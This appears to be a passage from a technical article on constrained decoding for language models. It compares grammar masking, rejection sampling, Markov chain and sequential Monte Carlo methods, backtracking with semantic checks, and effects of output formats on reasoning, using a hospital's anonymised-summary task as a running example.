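| Rejection sampling | 57.6% | 2.06 |
| CARS | 57.8% | 1.11 |
| Markov chain, ten steps | 56.9% | 10 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, ten texts | 56.7% | 10 |

Masking lowered accuracy by about five percentage points with the same model and grammar, which is good evidence that the distortion harms accuracy. Plain rejection sampling did as well as CARS here because about half of the model's queries already obeyed the grammar.

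CARS helps more when few outputs are valid. On a task requiring 100 valid XML files, rejection sampling did not finish within 2,000 attempts, while CARS needed about 440. On one SQL task, no exact method finished within that limit with the Qwen models. Parys and colleagues explain that CARS struggles when a violation becomes visible only late in the text, because each failed attempt then rules out very little. This is true of many semantic constraints; for example, a summary might be safe until its last phrase gives the date.

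### Weighing candidates against each other

The Markov chain method of Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues starts from a masked text and repeatedly proposes a replacement. In its simplest version, each proposal is a completely new masked text. The program accepts a switch from $y$ to $y'$ with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{\prod_t L_t(y')}{\prod_t L_t(y)}\right),$$

so it tends to move away from texts that masking made too likely. In the example, a switch from a "Helen" summary to an "A" summary always succeeds, since $0.9/0.01$ is far above 1, while the reverse succeeds once in 90 times. In the long run, the share of "Helen" summaries settles at the correct 9%. After ten steps it is still 34%, and the program has by then generated 11 texts.

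On the SQLite task, only 2 of 500 unconstrained outputs obeyed the grammar, so rejection sampling would need about 250 attempts for each valid file. Ten Markov chain steps take little computation by comparison. The files were starting points for a program that searches for bugs by running random variations of them. Starting from the best Markov chain version's files, the program covered 33.7% of SQLite's code branches in an hour, compared with 28.3% for files from plain masking.

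Sequential Monte Carlo works on several partial texts at once. Lew, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, proposed it as a way to enforce both syntactic and semantic constraints. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, developed a version with three repeating steps:

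1. **Extend.** Add a masked token to each unfinished text.
2. **Reweight.** Multiply each text's weight by $L_t$, which corrects the distortion, and by the ratio of its new semantic score to its old one.
3. **Resample.** Draw a new set of texts in proportion to the weights, so that promising texts are copied and poor ones disappear.

The semantic score can come from a check too slow to run on every possible next token, because the program runs it only once per text. In the four tasks, the checks simulated a plan to test whether it reached the stated goal, ran unfinished Python programs to look for errors, tested whether each SQL column belonged to a table in the query, and tested whether a partial molecule was chemically valid.

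| Task | Model alone | Masking | Sequential Monte Carlo with semantic checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stating the goal of a plan | 6.3% | 8.6% | 41.9% |
| Data science programs | 21.3% | not used | 40.7% |
| Questions into SQL | 53.1% | 55.9% | 62.0% |
| Molecules (drug-likeness out of 1) | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.58 |

Each run used ten texts, so the methods were not compared at equal compute. The added checks rarely took more than about 30 milliseconds per token. Loula and colleagues also tested a version that applied the weights only to finished texts, which is closer to how a regeneration loop checks its outputs. On three of the four tasks, checking during generation did at least as well as this version while using a tenth as many texts. They also found that correcting the distortion brought only modest gains, and that the semantic checks mattered more on most tasks.

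The methods can all be worked through by hand on the example of the two first words:

| Method | Summaries that begin with "Helen" | Cost in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Masking | 90% | one text |
| Rejection sampling | 9% | ten attempts on average |
| Grammar-aligned decoding | 90% of first outputs, 17% of second ones | one text each |
| AdapTrack | 9% | one text, with some backtracking |
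| CARS | 9% | two attempts on average |
| Markov chain, ten steps | 34% | 11 texts |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, ten texts | 39% | ten texts in parallel |

Sequential Monte Carlo does badly here because, in 35% of runs, all ten texts begin with "Helen", which leaves no better text to copy. The example has only two branches to learn about, far fewer than a real grammar, so it makes AdapTrack and CARS look better than they would in practice.

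Rejection sampling needs only finished outputs, while the other methods need direct access to the model's token probabilities. The tests above used open models with at most 70 billion parameters. A developer who uses a model through a company's API can often enforce a JSON schema, but can avoid the distortion only by using rejection sampling instead of the mask.

### How far decoding reaches into meaning

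Meaning is easiest to enforce during decoding in programming languages, because their rules about meaning are formal. For example, a program may use only variables it has already declared, and may not add a number to a list. An ordinary grammar cannot express these rules, because what is allowed next depends on the code already written.

Li, Rahili and Zhao handle this by rebuilding parts of the grammar as the program grows. Their parser records each variable's type and where in the program it is valid. If the model has begun to define a text variable, the parser allows a quoted string, an existing text variable or a function that returns text, and the mask blocks everything else. They built the system for a simplified version of Lua and used it to generate new rules for a video game. They prove that, with a few more restrictions, the programs also run without errors. However, a rule that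 gives the player the wrong reward would still pass every check.

*IterGen* (Ugare, Gumaste et al., 2025) lets a developer check the meaning of the output at chosen points and go back to regenerate parts of it. One command generates text up to the end of a given grammatical unit, such as a sentence or a column name, another shows the units written so far, and a third deletes the most recent ones. The paper's SQL program stops after each table or column name and looks it up in the database. If the name doesn't exist, the program deletes it and lets the model try again, up to 20 times.

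Across nine small models, an average of 29% of queries were correct without constraints, 35% with a grammar mask and 42% with these checks. The models that did worst under the mask gained most from the checks. But Llama-3-8B rose only from 46.4% to 47.6%, because a query can use real column names and still answer the wrong question.

Ugare and colleagues also ran a test closer to the hospital's problem, using prompts designed to make models reveal email addresses from their training data. Without checks, each model leaked between 45 and 67 addresses. With a check and backtracking, the models leaked none, using 4 to 7 extra tokens per answer. But an email address is an exact string, so this check has the same limit as the name search.

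Masking cannot enforce the hospital's actual rule in practice, because an exact mask would require a program to determine, for each candidate token, whether any safe summary could follow. Llama-3.1 has 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary, so running a judge on each one at every step is infeasible.

Checking after each phrase is more realistic. Loula and colleagues require that once a partial text scores zero, every continuation of it also scores zero. Anonymity nearly meets this condition, because no later detail can hide the writer once the summary has revealed her. The hospital's program could therefore pause after each detail, count the matching staff records and delete the last phrase if only one person fits. The summary must also mention the missing cover, but every summary lacks this at the start, so the program can only check for it later.

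The remaining obstacle is that checkers make mistakes, and checking more often causes more false rejections. If a checker wrongly rejects 1% of safe phrases and the program calls it 50 times per summary, about 39% of safe summaries will lose at least one phrase needlessly. Loula and colleagues list criticism from another language model as a possible source of semantic scores, but they did not use it in any of their four tasks.

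### Whether a fixed format harms reasoning

Masking could also make a model's answers worse by interfering with its reasoning. The best-known evidence is *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), in which Tam, Wu and colleagues had several models answer the same questions in plain language, under instructions to use a format such as JSON, and in JSON mode, which forces the output to be valid JSON but does not fix its fields. They report that format restrictions made reasoning worse, and that stricter restrictions generally made it worse still.

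Their later test of GPT-4o mini included a fourth condition, in which the decoder enforced a complete schema:

| Task | Plain language | Format instructions | JSON mode | Enforced schema |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School mathematics | 94.6% | 87.2% | 87.0% | 91.7% |
| Tracking swapped objects | 82.9% | 81.5% | 76.4% | 81.8% |
| Joining the last letters of words | 83.1% | 84.7% | 76.0% | 86.1% |

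These results do not fit the general claim well. The enforced schema was the strictest condition, yet it outperformed format instructions and JSON mode on all three tasks, and plain language on one. Scores also varied by several points between versions of the same prompt, so the small differences may be due to chance.

Field order explains one of the largest losses. On the last-letters task, every JSON-mode response from GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the answer before the reasoning. A model writes one token at a time, so reasoning that comes after the answer cannot improve it. A schema that puts the reasoning first would fix this.

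Some of the other losses probably came from output that could not be parsed. When the prompt specified a JSON schema, Claude 3 Haiku's score on the mathematics problems fell from 87% to 23%, and 60% of its JSON answers could not be parsed. Tam and colleagues conclude that parsing errors are not the main cause overall. That seems right for GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose score fell by 25 points with almost no parsing errors, but not for Haiku. Masking would have prevented Haiku's parsing errors, so they show a weakness of format instructions, not of constrained decoding.

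On classification tasks, JSON mode often matched or outperformed plain language, which Tam and colleagues attribute to the smaller set of possible answers. Parys and colleagues cite this study as evidence that the distortion from masking lowers accuracy, but the study changed the prompts and the layout as well as the decoding. Parys and colleagues' own SQL comparison is better evidence because it kept the model and the grammar the same.

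The models in the study are now several generations old. Many newer models write out their reasoning before starting the formatted answer, so a schema need not restrict that reasoning, and the losses may be smaller.

Older models can get the same benefit in two steps. Tam and colleagues had models answer in plain language and then convert the answer to the required format in a second call. Most models scored nearly the same as they did without a required format, although Llama 3 8B introduced some errors during conversion. Ugare and colleagues report that the CRANE system (Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) similarly combines unconstrained reasoning with constrained output and improves results on symbolic reasoning tests.

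### Decoding the form, checking the meaning and retrying

Masking and regeneration work well together because they deal with different faults. A mask would have prevented the code fences that spoiled Claude Haiku 4.5's first attempts in Verma's tests, leaving those retries for faults that a grammar can't prevent.

Suppose 76% of the hospital's drafts are valid JSON, 60% meet the confidentiality rule, and the two are independent. Then 46% of drafts pass both checks, and at least one of three attempts succeeds 84% of the time. If the decoder enforces valid JSON, 60% of drafts pass both checks, and at least one of three attempts succeeds 94% of the time. This assumes that masking doesn't change the share of drafts that meet the confidentiality rule. The "Helen" example shows that it may, so the hospital should measure that share with and without the mask.

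For each letter, the hospital could have the decoder enforce a schema with three fields in a fixed order:

1. a list of details that could identify the writer;
2. the type of complaint, chosen from a fixed list;
3. the summary.

The first field lets the model reason before it writes the summary. The program must delete that field before anyone sees the output, because it collects the facts the hospital wants to hide. The program then checks the summary against the staff database and has a judge review it. If either check fails, the program adds the reason to the prompt and tries again.

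A retry can replace part of a text instead of all of it. If a summary has five sentences and each is independently safe 70% of the time, only 17% of complete summaries are safe. Retrying complete summaries therefore requires generating about 30 sentences on average for each safe summary, while retrying each sentence until it passes requires about seven. If the sentences really are independent, the accepted summaries follow the same conditional distribution under both methods.

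However, sentences in a real summary depend on each other, so retrying them separately distorts the distribution just as masking does. An opening such as "The only pharmacist on duty that night" may pass a weak check but leave no safe way to continue. The program would then keep rewriting the second sentence even though the fault was in the first. A sensible rule is to retry a sentence two or three times before restarting the summary.

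When the program checks the output also matters. Ugare and colleagues had models write chart specifications in which each data field needed a suitable type. The model could write a field's name and type in either order, so the program waited for both before checking them. Checks of this kind raised Llama-3-8B's share of correct charts from 24.7% to 30.5%. The hospital's program would likewise have to wait for all the details in a combination, such as a job title and a date, before checking it.

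Backtracking also requires a way to avoid repeating the same mistake, especially at temperature zero. IterGen reduces a token's probability each time the program deletes it. With the setting used for SQL, a deleted token keeps 30% of its original probability after one deletion and 9% after two, before rescaling. Ugare and colleagues acknowledge that this penalty distorts the model's distribution. The deleted tokens cannot cause contextual drag, as a failed draft in a retry prompt can, because they are no longer in the text that the model continues.
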